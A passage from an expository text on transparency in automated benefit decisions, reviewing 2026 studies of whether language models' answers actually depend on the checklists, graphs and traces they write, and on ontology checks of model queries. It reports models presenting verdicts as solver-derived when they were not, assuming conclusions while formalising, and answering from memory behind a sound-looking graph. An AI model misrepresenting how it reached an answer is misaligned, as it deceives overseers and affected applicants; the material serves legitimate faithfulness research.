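Suppose the shared layer's "reason" field for refusal-17 contains "score below minimum". If programs present this text as the reason the office gave, it is an attribution. If a statistics program counts every such entry as a refusal caused by a low score, the field works as a causal claim, and the letters sent at 10:42 because of the fault will inflate the count. The database contents are identical in both cases, so somebody has to read the documentation and the programs that rely on the field to tell which use applies.

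Even whether the text is the office's claim may be disputed. A template produced it, a fault may have sent it, and no clerk read it, so the office could reasonably deny ever claiming that the score caused the refusal. Under Case's rules, a disputed attribution can't go in the shared layer. The layer could still record that a letter to Mara contained those words, if nobody disputes that.

A field meant for reasons may also contain none. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) examined 25 statements of reasons from 25 online platforms, taken from the EU's public database of decisions to restrict content or accounts. The database has a field for explaining why the content fell under the rule that the platform cited. In 18 of the 25 statements, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text gave such an explanation. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

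The exact proportions may not generalise, because a language model coded the statements, with Brandes checking the coding, and most of the statements came from a single day. But the examples show that requiring a field doesn't ensure an answer. If the office wrote "score below minimum", a neutral record can attribute those words to the office but can't add to the explanation.

### Acting on a disputed record

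Suppose Mara asks whether the office would pay her if she sent in her employment record. A neutral layer can't answer by itself. It might contain the attribution

Asserts(office, S := 30 + 25R + U)

where S is now her score, as in the scoring model. But to compute her score, a program has to take the equation out of the attribution and use it as a premise. It has to do the same with the manager's ranking of speed above accuracy before it can rank the options for Mara's claim. Any program that predicts, advises or decides has to reason from some framework's causal or normative claims.

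This doesn't always mean choosing between the rival frameworks. A program can adopt each in turn and compare the results:

| Question | On the office's account | On the lawyer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Would a complete record have got Mara an award? | Yes, because she would have scored 66 | Yes, because the program would then have compared her score of 66 with the minimum |
| Would a minimum of 40 have got her an award? | Yes, because she scored 41 | No, because the program refuses incomplete claims first |

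As far as these two accounts go, the program can safely advise Mara to send in her record. On the second question, it can only report the disagreement or pick a side. Reporting the disagreement is a good answer for Mara's lawyer, but it is less useful to a manager who has to decide today whether to lower the minimum.

The office also has to decide whether to pay Mara while the dispute continues. Brandes distinguishes a claim, which may stay disputed, from a *disposition*, the status that somebody with authority, or a rule, assigns in response. In one constructed example, three people split two to one over whether to label an item in a dataset as a medical device. The dataset can't be released with two labels for the item, so a reviewer applies a written policy and picks one. The record keeps the dissenting vote and a note that the label doesn't establish that the product is legally a medical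 device.

The office could treat Mara's claim similarly. It might refuse payment until the appeal, based on its own account, and record that this decision doesn't establish that her score caused refusal-17. Brandes argues that a reader should be able to use such a record to explain the status, see its limits, re-derive the decision and challenge it. The record therefore has to include, among other things, why the matter was unsettled, who decided it under which rule, what must stay true for the status to hold, and where to send a challenge. None of the 25 real statements said where to send a challenge, though the versions platforms sent to affected users may have.

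This partly reconciles the two designs. The statement "On 3 April the office adopted its own account in order to decide about payment" reports an event, so both sides can accept it whatever they think of the account. The office's commitment to the account is part of its decision, and the shared record can describe that commitment without adopting the account.

However, the arrangement depends on honest records. Brandes made 164 copies of three constructed records and put one defect in each copy. Checking the copies against the format's schema caught all 51 that lacked a required property and none of the other 113, whose defects included emptied fields and broken links between fields. Brandes wrote further checks that caught the rest, but a record in which a split vote was falsely changed to a unanimous one passed every check. An auditor would need a log that the person who made the decision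 didn't write to expose that change.

Neutrality can also obscure how strong the evidence for a claim is. Case's design treats "this claim is well supported" as one more claim to attribute. Suppose the logs prove that the fault triggered Mara's letter. The record would still list the auditor's finding beside the office's original explanation, each as an attributed claim. Readers could use the provenance to work out which to believe, but a busy clerk might see two equally credible opinions.

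### Which purposes favour each design

| Purpose | What to put in the shared layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An appeal, audit or lawsuit | References and attributions | Each side can use the record without first conceding the point in dispute |
| Exchanging records between offices under different laws | References and attributions | A policy may justify a refusal under one statute and not under another |
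| Predicting outcomes, finding faults or advising applicants | A causal model, with its author and version | The program needs causal premises, and people need to know which ones it used |
| Deciding claims | A causal model, norms and weights that somebody has authority to adopt | The office has to reach one result and answer for it |

The same office may need both designs, so that its decision system reasons from an adopted framework and its case archive records which framework that was. The factory in the CausalTrace study is closer to the third row. Its operators want to know which part is missing, and a store that only listed what each of them believed would not help them much.

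Causal claims that nobody disputes can reasonably go in the shared layer or be attributed to each side. Putting "An incomplete record lowers the score by 25 points" in the shared layer, for example, would save both sides from stating it separately. But if an auditor later challenges the claim, the office has to turn it into an attribution and find every program that relied on it. That risk is small in a single appeal, where the parties know each other's positions, but larger in a national archive that people with unknown views will use for decades. There, attributing even undisputed causal claims seems worth the inconvenience.

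## Whether a language model's answer depends on the structure it shows

Suppose the office replaces scorer-4 with a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The model reads an applicant's file, fills in a checklist and then writes a decision. Under the office's rule, a claim succeeds only if every item is true.

| Checklist item | Mara's claim |
|---|---|
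| Her income is below the limit | False |
| Her rent is within the permitted range | True |
| She lives in the district | True |

The model writes "refuse". Mara can read the checklist, which implies a refusal, but she may still not know why the model refused her claim.

### Inspectable, traceable, faithful and correct

People who call a system "transparent" may have any of several properties in mind, and a system can have one without the next.

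| Property | Meaning | An example that lacks the next property |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectable | People can read and edit the system's knowledge | The office publishes all its rules, but Mara's letter doesn't say which of them led to the refusal |
| Traceable | People can follow each conclusion back to the premises and steps given for it | The letter includes the checklist and the rule, but the model refused because of Mara's address and would have done so whatever the checklist contained |
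| Faithful | The answer really depends on the stated reasoning | The model refused because of the income item, but that item is wrong, because the model read 1,900 a month as 1,900 a week |
| Correct | The answer is right | |

An answer can also be correct but unfaithful, meaning that the model reached it in a way it doesn't show. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) turns a model's written reasoning into a graph of which steps support which, then measures how much the model's predictions also depend on earlier steps that the graph doesn't count as support. On mathematical and multi-step questions, this measure of unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct. So a high rate of correct decisions wouldn't show that the office's checklists are genuine explanations.

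A useful test of faithfulness edits the structure so that it implies a different answer, because not every change to the reasoning should change the answer. If Mara's income and rent each disqualify her, for example, correcting only one still leaves a refusal.

### The argument for transparency

The case for explicit structures usually runs like this:

1. The system writes its reasoning as an explicit structure, which people can read and edit.
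2. The structure implies the answer.
3. The system produces the answer from the structure.
4. Therefore, people who read the structure can see how the system reached its answer, and people who edit it can change the answer.

Anyone can check the first two premises by looking at the output, but the third is about how the model produced it. *Causal-Audit* (2026) is a recent example of the argument. It objects to ordinary written reasoning partly because the text may not causally support the model's answer, and it presents explicit causal graphs as an auditable alternative. The objection is a good one, but it also applies to graphs, because a model can draw a graph and then reach its answer in some other way.

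For a reasoner, the third premise holds by construction. Let X be Mara's file, M the structure and Y the answer. A reasoner computes

Y = C(M)

where C is a fixed procedure. It may have several justifications to choose from, but it has nothing except M to work with. Mara's address can't affect the result unless somebody has put it in M.

A language model that writes a checklist and then an answer computes something more like

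Y = f(X, M)

because the file and the checklist are both in front of it when it answers. Training determines f, and nobody has written down what it is. The model may rely on the checklist, on the file or on both. As long as the two point to the same answer, the output looks the same in every case. To tell them apart, someone has to intervene on M while leaving X alone.

### Editing the structure

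In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this test on twelve models. They chose four benchmarks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the structure, so they knew what the new answer should be after each edit.

| Benchmark | Task | Structure | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | Six to eight rubric items, each true or false | Count the true items |
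| AVeriTeC | Decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim | One to seven yes-or-no questions | Combine the answers into a verdict |
| TabFact | Decide whether a statement about a table is true | A formal query | Run the query |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | A line-by-line trace of the variables | Work out the returned value from the trace |

Each model first wrote a structure and an answer. Somov and colleagues then edited the structure, placed the edited version at the start of the model's reply and had the model write only the final answer. The prompt still included the original question. In one chemistry example, a model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of the seven to false, the model correctly lowered the grade to 6.

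Editing a trace can show whether a model relies on it or works from the code. Suppose a Python function adds 1 to its input to get y, then doubles y. For an input of 3, the correct trace has y = 4, and the function returns 8. If the trace is edited to y = 7, a model that relies on the trace should answer 14, while a model that works from the code will still answer 8.

The study has two main measures. F_ID is the share of cases in which the model's first answer matches its own structure, so that C(M) = Y. F_Strong is the share in which this holds and the second answer also matches the edited structure, so that C(M\*) = Y\* as well. The gap between them shows how much of the apparent consistency disappears after an edit. These averages are calculated from the published results for all twelve models:

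| Benchmark | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after | Gap, in points | Share of consistent answers that survived the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 46% | 18 | 72% |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 46% | 24 | 65% |
| TabFact | 29% | 22% | 7 | 75% |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 23% | 24 | 49% |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of around 18 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks. That range matches their results only if the largest model is excluded, but including it changes the range only slightly.

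The low figure for TabFact isn't reassuring, because models' answers there rarely matched their own queries to begin with and so had little consistency to lose. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, never gave a consistent answer on TabFact, so its gap is zero. The last column avoids this problem, and its figures for TabFact and RiceChem are similar.

Larger models did better on RiceChem, where the strongest had gaps of 6 to 13 points. On CRUXEval, larger models tended to do worse. In the Qwen 3 family, the gap was 13 points for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters) and 58 for the largest (235 billion), although it didn't rise steadily in between. This is probably because a model that is good at code can work out the result from the function without the trace. A rubric grade is harder to get without counting the items.

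Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern in ordinary written reasoning. They corrupted one step, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the error led to a wrong final answer in 4% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22% on general-knowledge questions and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. On the hard set's multi-step arithmetic, a wrong number in the corrupted step carried through in 64.5% of cases. These results suggest that the written steps reveal little about where the answer came from when the task is easy.

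If the office's model could judge most claims without working through its checklists, the checklists might have little effect on its answers, though this may not be true of every task. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested two small Qwen 3 models on chains of lookups among made-up words and found that the larger model depended more on its stated steps.

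The same study raises a problem with edit tests. If a model changes its answer after reading an edited step, we learn that it can use the step, but not that it used its own version the first time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore also left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the place where it had stated the step. The replacements came from a run in which the step had a different result. For the larger model, editing the text produced the predicted new answer in 88% of cases, and replacing the activations did so in 77%.

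The second method's limits may explain part of that difference, since replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the question worked only 83% of the time. But Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane are probably right that scores from edit tests are best treated as upper bounds. If so, Somov and colleagues' figures for consistency after an edit are, if anything, slightly too high.

### Correcting and corrupting edits

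A correcting edit replaces a wrong structure with the right one, as when a clerk notices the mistake about Mara's income and changes the first item to true. A corrupting edit, which Somov and colleagues call "counterfactual", puts an error into a structure that was right. They used both kinds, and models followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones. The difference was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and smallest on AVeriTeC.

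This is a problem for the office, because clerks would mostly be making corrections. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Somov and colleagues could correct only the structures that a model had got wrong, and corrupt only those it had got right. The corrected problems were therefore ones that were already difficult for the model, and it may also have had more trouble applying the rule to them.

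It's also debatable whether a model *should* follow a corrupting edit. In the Python example, 8 is the right answer to the question, so a programmer would be glad that the model ignored the false trace. But a doctor who had deliberately changed an item on a diagnostic checklist would want the model to follow the change. Ignoring the edit shows the same lack of dependence on the structure in both cases, and the standard prompt didn't specify which source the model should follow when they conflict.

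### Stronger instructions and further training

Somov and colleagues next tried to make two models follow the structure. In their strongest prompt, they told the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. They also trained the models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies. The preferred reply in each pair followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original answer. The table gives the share of cases that were consistent both before and after an edit.

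| Model and method | RiceChem | AVeriTeC | TabFact | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, standard prompt | 52% | 31% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B, strongest prompt | 63% | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen 3 8B, further training | 73% | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard prompt | 27% | 26% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongest prompt | 17% | 35% | 9% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, further training | 29% | 29% | 18% | 34% |

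The prompts helped in some cases and hurt in others. Training worked better, but Qwen's figure in the table fell slightly on AVeriTeC, even though its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its consistency before any edit rose from 72% to 93%. Anyone who looked only at its unedited output would have wrongly concluded that the checklists now explained the verdicts much better.

In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) got more consistent gains with free-text reasoning. They replaced single steps with irrelevant facts, measured how much less likely the original answer became, and trained models on the examples in which the replacement had a large effect. For Qwen 3 8B on grade-school arithmetic, replacing a step made the original answer about 1.8 times less likely before training and about 3.8 times less likely after. Accuracy held up in most of their tests, though Mistral 7B's fell from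 50% to 41% on the same arithmetic problems. The method also has an inherent drawback, since a model that depends more on its written steps is easier to mislead with a wrong one.

### Calculating the answer outside the model

A simpler remedy is to have the model fill in only the checklist, while an ordinary program applies the rule and returns the decision. If a clerk changes Mara's income item to true, the program awards the claim, whatever the model would have written.

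Somov and colleagues tested this arrangement with eight models. Each model had to pass its structure to a tool, and the tool's result counted as the model's answer. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap fell below 3 points. The exceptions were mainly small models that couldn't reliably copy the structure into the tool call. Gemma 2 2B, for example, still had a gap of 26 points on RiceChem. The size of the improvement is less certain than the final gap, because they report two different starting gaps for some models, such as 41 and 63 points for Qwen 3 8B on AVeriTeC.

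They conclude that much of the original gap came from models' difficulty in applying the rule without help, and not simply from models ignoring the structure. That is plausible for rubrics. On CRUXEval, however, they also think that the stronger models were bypassing the trace. Adding the tool can't separate these explanations, because it removes both the difficult calculation and the chance to answer from the original question. The office doesn't need to know which explanation is right, since a clerk's correction takes effect either way.

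With this arrangement, the third premise of the transparency argument holds in the same way as it does for a reasoner. It holds because of how the system is designed, and the model itself may be no more faithful than before.

### Training models to write executable graphs

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to write graphs that a program can run. Some nodes hold numbers from the question, and others apply an operation to earlier nodes. The value of the last node is the answer. The models learned first from example graphs and then through reinforcement learning. In the second stage, each model wrote 16 candidate graphs per problem and earned rewards for valid, correct ones that resembled a reference graph.

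In the main experiments, the program's result was the only answer, so the answer depended on the graph by design. This approach had the best accuracy on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, it reached only 19%, compared with 61% for reinforcement learning on free-form reasoning. Senatorov and colleagues suspect that free-form methods benefit on MATH from solutions the models had seen in training. Many of these problems may also not fit a graph of arithmetic operations.

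To study faithfulness, they had the models write their own answer after the graph, and added a reward for agreement between the two. They then compared the accuracy of the graph's result with that of the stated answer. They also edited graphs, following Somov and colleagues' method.

| | GSM8K+ | iGSM | MATH | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap, prompting only | 12.1 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 14.3 |
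| Accuracy gap, after learning from examples | 28.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 11.8 |
| Accuracy gap, after reinforcement learning | 31.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Consistent before and after an edit, prompting only | 0% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 28.8% |
| Consistent before and after an edit, after reinforcement learning | 0% | 48.2% | 40.2% | 52.4% |

On three benchmarks, training greatly reduced or nearly closed the gap and made answers follow edits far more often, but about half of the cases or more still failed the test. The exact percentages should be read with some caution. For Llama 3.2 3B on iGSM, the study reports 98% consistency before the edit, 66% after it and 50% for both together. If all three figures covered the same problems, the combined figure would have to be at least 63%.

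GSM8K+ is the exception. It consists of grade-school word problems that each redefine the arithmetic signs. For example, "+" might mean "add the numbers and subtract 2", so that 3 + 4 = 5. The prompt includes the new definitions, and the program uses them when it runs the graph. Training raised the graphs' average accuracy from about 12% to 32%, but the stated answers ended up almost always wrong, so the gap widened from 12.1 to 31.9 points.

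After training, Qwen 3 4B's graphs gave the right result in 44% of cases, but its stated answers were right in 0.2%. Of all its stated answers, 42% matched the answers to the *original* problems, which used ordinary arithmetic. Senatorov and colleagues think the model had memorised these problems, and their tests suggest the problems were in its training data. The model could also have defaulted to ordinary arithmetic, which would give the same numbers. On either explanation, it wrote a sound graph and then got its answer some other way, even though its training had rewarded agreement between the two.

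### Newer models and other structures

These two studies tested rubrics, checklists, queries, traces and graphs, most of them short, but no ontologies. An ontology with hundreds of axioms would be much harder for a model to apply without help, so the gaps might be larger, but this is a guess.

The models were also small or fairly old. Somov and colleagues' largest model had 235 billion parameters, but they switched off the Qwen 3 models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning training may well change the results. In Jia and Mu's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way carried injected errors into its answer less often than the other models. That makes it more robust, but it also means that editing its steps affects its answer less.

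*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from larger and more recent models. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each model translated a clause and a hypothesis into logic and reported whether the clause entailed the hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The solver Z3 also determined this relation from the model's formulas.

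All five models sometimes reported a definite verdict as if a solver had produced it, when running the solver gave "neither". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen 2.5 72B, though excluding invalid formulas lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". One of their clauses lets the recipient use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The agreement might not state that purpose, so the clause doesn't strictly limit the recipient to stated purposes, though it is easy to read it that way.

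The models' own verdicts were nevertheless more accurate than the solver's. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its formulas itself, 83.0% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74.5% when Z3 judged them. The formulas sometimes left out an assumption or contained a mistake, and the model could make up for this by drawing on what it had read, but Z3 couldn't. An office that wanted the most accurate decisions might therefore prefer the model's verdict, but it could then no longer present the formulas as the reason for the decision.

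This experiment compares verdicts with unedited structures, so it corresponds to the first of Somov and colleagues' two measures. It shows that the problem occurred in well-known models from early 2026. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

### Why the model wrote that structure

Now suppose the office does everything right. The model fills in the checklist, and a separate program applies the rule and refuses Mara's claim because the income item is false. The refusal is inspectable and traceable, and it depends on the checklist, but nobody can see why the model marked that item false. The model may have misread her payslip. Or her address may have biased it towards refusal, leading it to fill in a checklist that would produce one. The program would return the same decision in both cases.

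In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into axioms and prove the conclusions in the proof assistant Lean. Lean can't check whether the axioms match the English. When a model wrote the axioms and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no sign that it systematically distorted the axioms to make a proof work. The models usually reported failure instead.

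The results changed when the models had to commit to the axioms before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 added axioms of its own 107 times in 909 runs, most often by assuming the conclusion it was supposed to prove. A program could easily find these additions by comparing the two stages.

DeepSeek-R1's errors came earlier and were harder to spot. In one problem, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a claim about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was valid and the answer was right, but the translation had assumed the step that needed an argument, that Tokyo was the last summer Olympics. Kim and colleagues used a second language model as a judge, and it missed the error.

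Tools can hide other weaknesses too. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes models that used a code tool to try out numbers where the problem called for a mathematical argument, so a correct final answer concealed poor reasoning. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model can also make mistakes in deciding whether to call a tool and in using the result.

The office can investigate the model's reasons to some extent by changing the file and letting the model fill in the checklist. If changing only Mara's street turns the income item from false to true, her address was affecting an item that should depend on her payslip. This would take many trials and would find only the influences that somebody had thought to test.

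Mara needs less than that for her own appeal. She can compare "income is below the limit: false" with her payslip, see that it's wrong and ask a clerk to correct it, without knowing why the model wrote it. A separate program makes the decision, and it will use the corrected entry.

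## Ontologies as checks on answers and as descriptions of trained models

When a separate program applies the office's rule, the decision depends on the checklist by design. An ontology can also be useful when the model's answer doesn't depend on it. A program can compare a finished answer with the ontology and flag any conflict, or researchers can experiment on a trained model and organise the results as an ontology. Because both uses leave the ontology outside the model, the model doesn't have to reason from it, but the flags and descriptions still have to be right.

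### Three questions about Dublin

Suppose Mara's lawyer asks the office's language model how many incomplete claims the office refused in March. The model writes a query, runs it on the office's graph and reports the result. The query may run without an error but answer a different question.

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) measures how well checks derived from an ontology find such mistakes. When a check flags a query, the model can revise its answer once. The paper's example uses an invented ontology in which only people have birth dates and birthplaces, and nothing is both a person and a city. The graph also stores city populations, but the ontology doesn't declare the relation "population".

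| Question | What the model's query looks up | Right answer? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's birth date | No | Flagged, because a city can't have a birth date |
| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Yes | Flagged, because the ontology doesn't declare "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | No | Passed, because every type fits the ontology |

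The first query also returns an empty result, so a program could catch that mistake without an ontology by asking the model to try again whenever a result is empty. An ontology check is worth having only if it finds errors that this rule misses.

### Results on a protein database

The main tests used UniProt, a public database of proteins. Seven models each answered 210 questions three times, which gave 4,410 answers. Of these, 3,383 contained a query that the checks could examine, and about 15.5% of those were wrong.

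Orzechowski and colleagues compared several ontologies. The curated ontology is the one UniProt publishes. The data-derived ontology summarizes which classes and relations occur together in the data, and allows any pattern that occurs at least five times. They also used a language model as a judge. The last column of the table counts the flagged answers that changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when the model revised them.

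| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that fell on wrong answers | Fixed / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 17.1% | 28 / 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 29.9% | 3 / 1 |
| Language-model judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 31.3% | 40 / 83 |
| Retry on an empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 81.3% | 2 / 0 |

The curated ontology flagged roughly 100 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. Wrong answers made up 17.1% of its flags, compared with the 15.5% expected from flagging at random, a difference small enough to be chance. The data-derived ontology's flags were more reliable, but it missed more than 90% of the wrong answers.

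Acting on the curated ontology's flags still did slightly more good than harm, because the models usually kept their answers when those were correct. Much of the benefit seems to have come from having the models check their answers again, though. In another condition, the message "Please re-check your answer" alone fixed 20.2% of the flagged wrong answers, compared with 28.3% for a message specifying which axiom the query had broken, but it also led the models to change fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The planned comparison between the two messages found no detectable difference in accuracy.

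The results also depend on how often a model is wrong. On 170 UniProt questions written by people, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 11.8% correctly, and the curated ontology's flags were 8.7 points more precise than random ones. On a similar set for Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, the flags were no better than random.

### Why the checks flag correct answers

Two annotators examined 32 correct answers that the curated ontologies had flagged across four graphs. They agreed that 17 of the flags came from terms the ontology didn't declare, like "population" in the Dublin example. They traced another 11 to the closed-world reading of the axioms.

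The second kind could arise with axiom 4, from which an OWL reasoner inferred that Mara is an applicant. A check that treats the axiom as a constraint flags a correct answer about refusal-17 because the database doesn't list the person refused as an applicant.

Published ontologies also don't match their own data. UniProt's ontology defines the values of the relation "maximum" as floating-point numbers, but all 139 values in the data are integers. Rhea's omits four relations that the data use at least 15,000 times each. The check based on Rhea's ontology flagged between 23% and 63% of correct answers, depending on the model.

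Repairing an ontology's vocabulary doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. On a private graph of nearly a billion triples, most false alarms seemed to occur because the data and the ontology used different identifiers for the same things. An expert spent three hours matching 115 terms, but the share of correct answers flagged then rose from between 56% and 73% to between 70% and 85%, depending on the model. Perhaps axioms that had previously matched nothing in the data now applied to it and caused new false alarms.

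### Errors that break no axiom

Orzechowski and colleagues also put artificial faults into correct queries. Of these faults, 245 changed what a query meant without changing its form, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum, or a count of all items with a count of distinct ones. The curated and data-derived ontologies caught none of them.

Neither did three "masked" ontologies, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from a summary of UniProt's data in which meaningless codes replaced the names. The masking made it harder for the model to reproduce the published ontology from memory.

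All these ontologies failed because the check compares the model's query only with the ontology, not with the lawyer's question. Suppose the lawyer asks for the lowest score that earned an award in March, and the model's query returns the highest. The correct query would use the same classes and relations in the same places, since both queries select scores of claims that led to awards. Better domain, range or disjointness axioms would not help, because the wrong query doesn't violate any sensible axiom of those kinds.

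The annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21 of those, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, like the query about people born in Dublin. In another 13, it used the wrong filter or scope. A check on types could have flagged almost none of the missed errors, even with a perfect ontology.

One ontology, which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote from the summary with the real names, did flag 25.7% of the changes of meaning. But it also flagged 29.4% of the correct queries, so its flags don't show that it could distinguish changes of meaning from correct queries.

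### A language model as the judge

A language-model judge has an advantage because it reads the question along with the query, the results and the answer. It caught all 41 changes of meaning that it judged. On real answers, where each model judged its own work, the judge flagged more than twice as many wrong answers as the curated ontology did, and about the same share of correct ones.

Acting on the judge's flags nevertheless left fewer correct answers. After reading its reasons, the models corrected 40 of the wrong answers it had flagged and changed 83 of the flagged correct answers to wrong ones, a little under a fifth of each group. This may be because a fluent objection persuades a model about as easily when it is mistaken as when it is sound. A terse complaint about a range axiom may be easier to dismiss.

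The office could avoid this by sending the judge's flags to a clerk instead of back to the model. At the rates in this study, the clerk would review about two correct answers for every wrong one. That ratio might be tolerable for benefit decisions, where a wrongful refusal does serious harm, but probably not for routine questions about statistics.

### Two advantages for the data-derived ontology

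Orzechowski and colleagues registered their main comparisons before they examined any test answers, so they could not pick a flattering comparison afterwards. The two comparisons about checking used the artificial faults, not the real answers. In the first, the curated ontology flagged 8.6 points more of the correct queries than the data-derived one and caught 22.3 points fewer of the "type swaps", which replace a class, relation or individual in the query with one of a different type.

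Orzechowski and colleagues point out that the design favours the data-derived ontology in two ways. That ontology summarises the same graph that the checks run on, so it can't flag any pattern that occurs there five times or more. They also generated the type swaps from its record of which classes and relations occur together, so nearly every swap produced a pattern missing from that record. The curated ontology did worse on swaps between distantly connected items, but the study didn't establish a difference for closer ones.

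Most type swaps were also easy to detect without any ontology. The rule of retrying on an empty result caught 79.2% of all artificial faults with no false alarms, but only 2.5% of the real wrong answers. A developer who tested a check only on artificial faults would therefore be badly misled about its value.

In the second comparison, the curated ontology flagged 15.7 points more correct queries than the masked ontologies did on average. But the masked ontologies caught only 5.0% of real wrong answers, and any check can reduce its false alarms by flagging less. The result therefore supports the narrow conclusion that an ontology's official status doesn't make it a reliable check on answers.

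### What this implies for causes and values

The study tested axioms about types, not claims about causes or values. Its results still give some reason to be pessimistic about checking such claims, because wrong ones often fit the types.

The office's and the lawyer's rival accounts of refusal-17, for example, link only events, so both satisfy the axiom about what can cause what. The triples "speed, outweighs, accuracy" and "accuracy, outweighs, speed" each connect two values, so a type check would accept either. Reversing the ranking is much like replacing a minimum with a maximum. A check could flag the reversal if the ontology already contained the opposite ranking, but it would then enforce that ranking without testing whether it is right.

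Norms are more promising. If the ontology includes a rule against refusing a claim with a missing record, and Mara's record is marked as missing in her file, a program can flag the refusal. This goes further than the UniProt tests, but it would probably raise false alarms whenever the rule has an exception that nobody has entered. And if the ontology lists only speed and accuracy as values, a check for undeclared terms would flag a caseworker who cites an applicant's dignity, even if dignity is a good reason.

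As a remedy, Orzechowski and colleagues suggest comparing the ontology with a summary of the data before publishing it. That works for "population", because the data show that cities have populations. It works less well for causes, because you generally can't tell from records of past decisions what caused them. It could be harmful for norms. If the office had made a habit of refusing incomplete claims without reading them, an ontology that permitted whatever the office had done at least five times would permit this too.

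### Describing a classifier by removing things from images

The office could test whether Mara's address affected her checklist by changing her street and running the model again. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, do something similar to programs that classify images, and they store the results as an ontology. Their method needs only to send the classifier an image and read its scores. For a picture of a macaw, it works like this:

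1. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts it sees, such as "eye", "beak" and "feathers". Nobody has to supply a list in advance.
2. A second model finds the pixels that belong to each concept.
3. A third model removes one concept and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The classifier scores the edited image.

The contribution of concept k to the classification of image x is the drop in the score:

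s(x, k) = f(x) − f(x without k)

where f is the classifier's score for the class it originally chose. This is an intervention on the model's input, so it gives better evidence about what the classifier uses than a record of which concepts usually appear in images of macaws.

Each trial becomes an individual in an OWL graph, linked to the image and the concept, with a record of the drop. A query averages the drops over many images, and a language model turns the results into a report on the class. The graph contains no axiom that beaks matter for macaws, so any such finding comes from the averages. A reader who doubts a sentence in the report can trace it to the averages and then to the edited images, which would not be possible with a bare claim about the classifier.

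Russo and colleagues ranked the three most influential concepts for each of five models that match images with text. The accuracy of one model, CLIP ViT-B/16, fell from 69% on the original images to 23% when they removed one of the three concepts and to 7% when they removed all three. The method can also reveal when models rely on odd concepts. For images of volleyball, all five models seemed to rely on people's hair, and SigLIP also relied on "youth".

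The averages can be hard to interpret because the concepts cover different amounts of the image. A sample report on macaws concludes that the classifier depends mostly on "high-level category cues", because removing "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" or "plumage" lowered the score far more than removing "beak" or "eye". But the first four terms name the whole bird. Erasing the parrot presumably erases its beak and eyes too, so the finding may show only that the classifier needs a bird in the picture. The graph records how much of the image each concept covers, so a query could adjust for size. Russo and colleagues did adjust for size when they ranked concepts for the five image-and-text models.

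Removing one concept at a time can also hide a cause. If either the beak or the feathers is enough for the classifier to recognise a macaw, removing just one changes little, so both appear unimportant. The same problem arose with Mara's refusal when a low score and a fault would each have produced the letter.

The filling-in could also have affected the results. Russo and colleagues compared the edited images with the originals using a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. They found little difference and concluded that the drops reflect the missing concepts. This is reassuring about the edits overall, but in a particular image the classifier could still have reacted to whatever the third model used to fill the gap.

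### The same evidence in three formats

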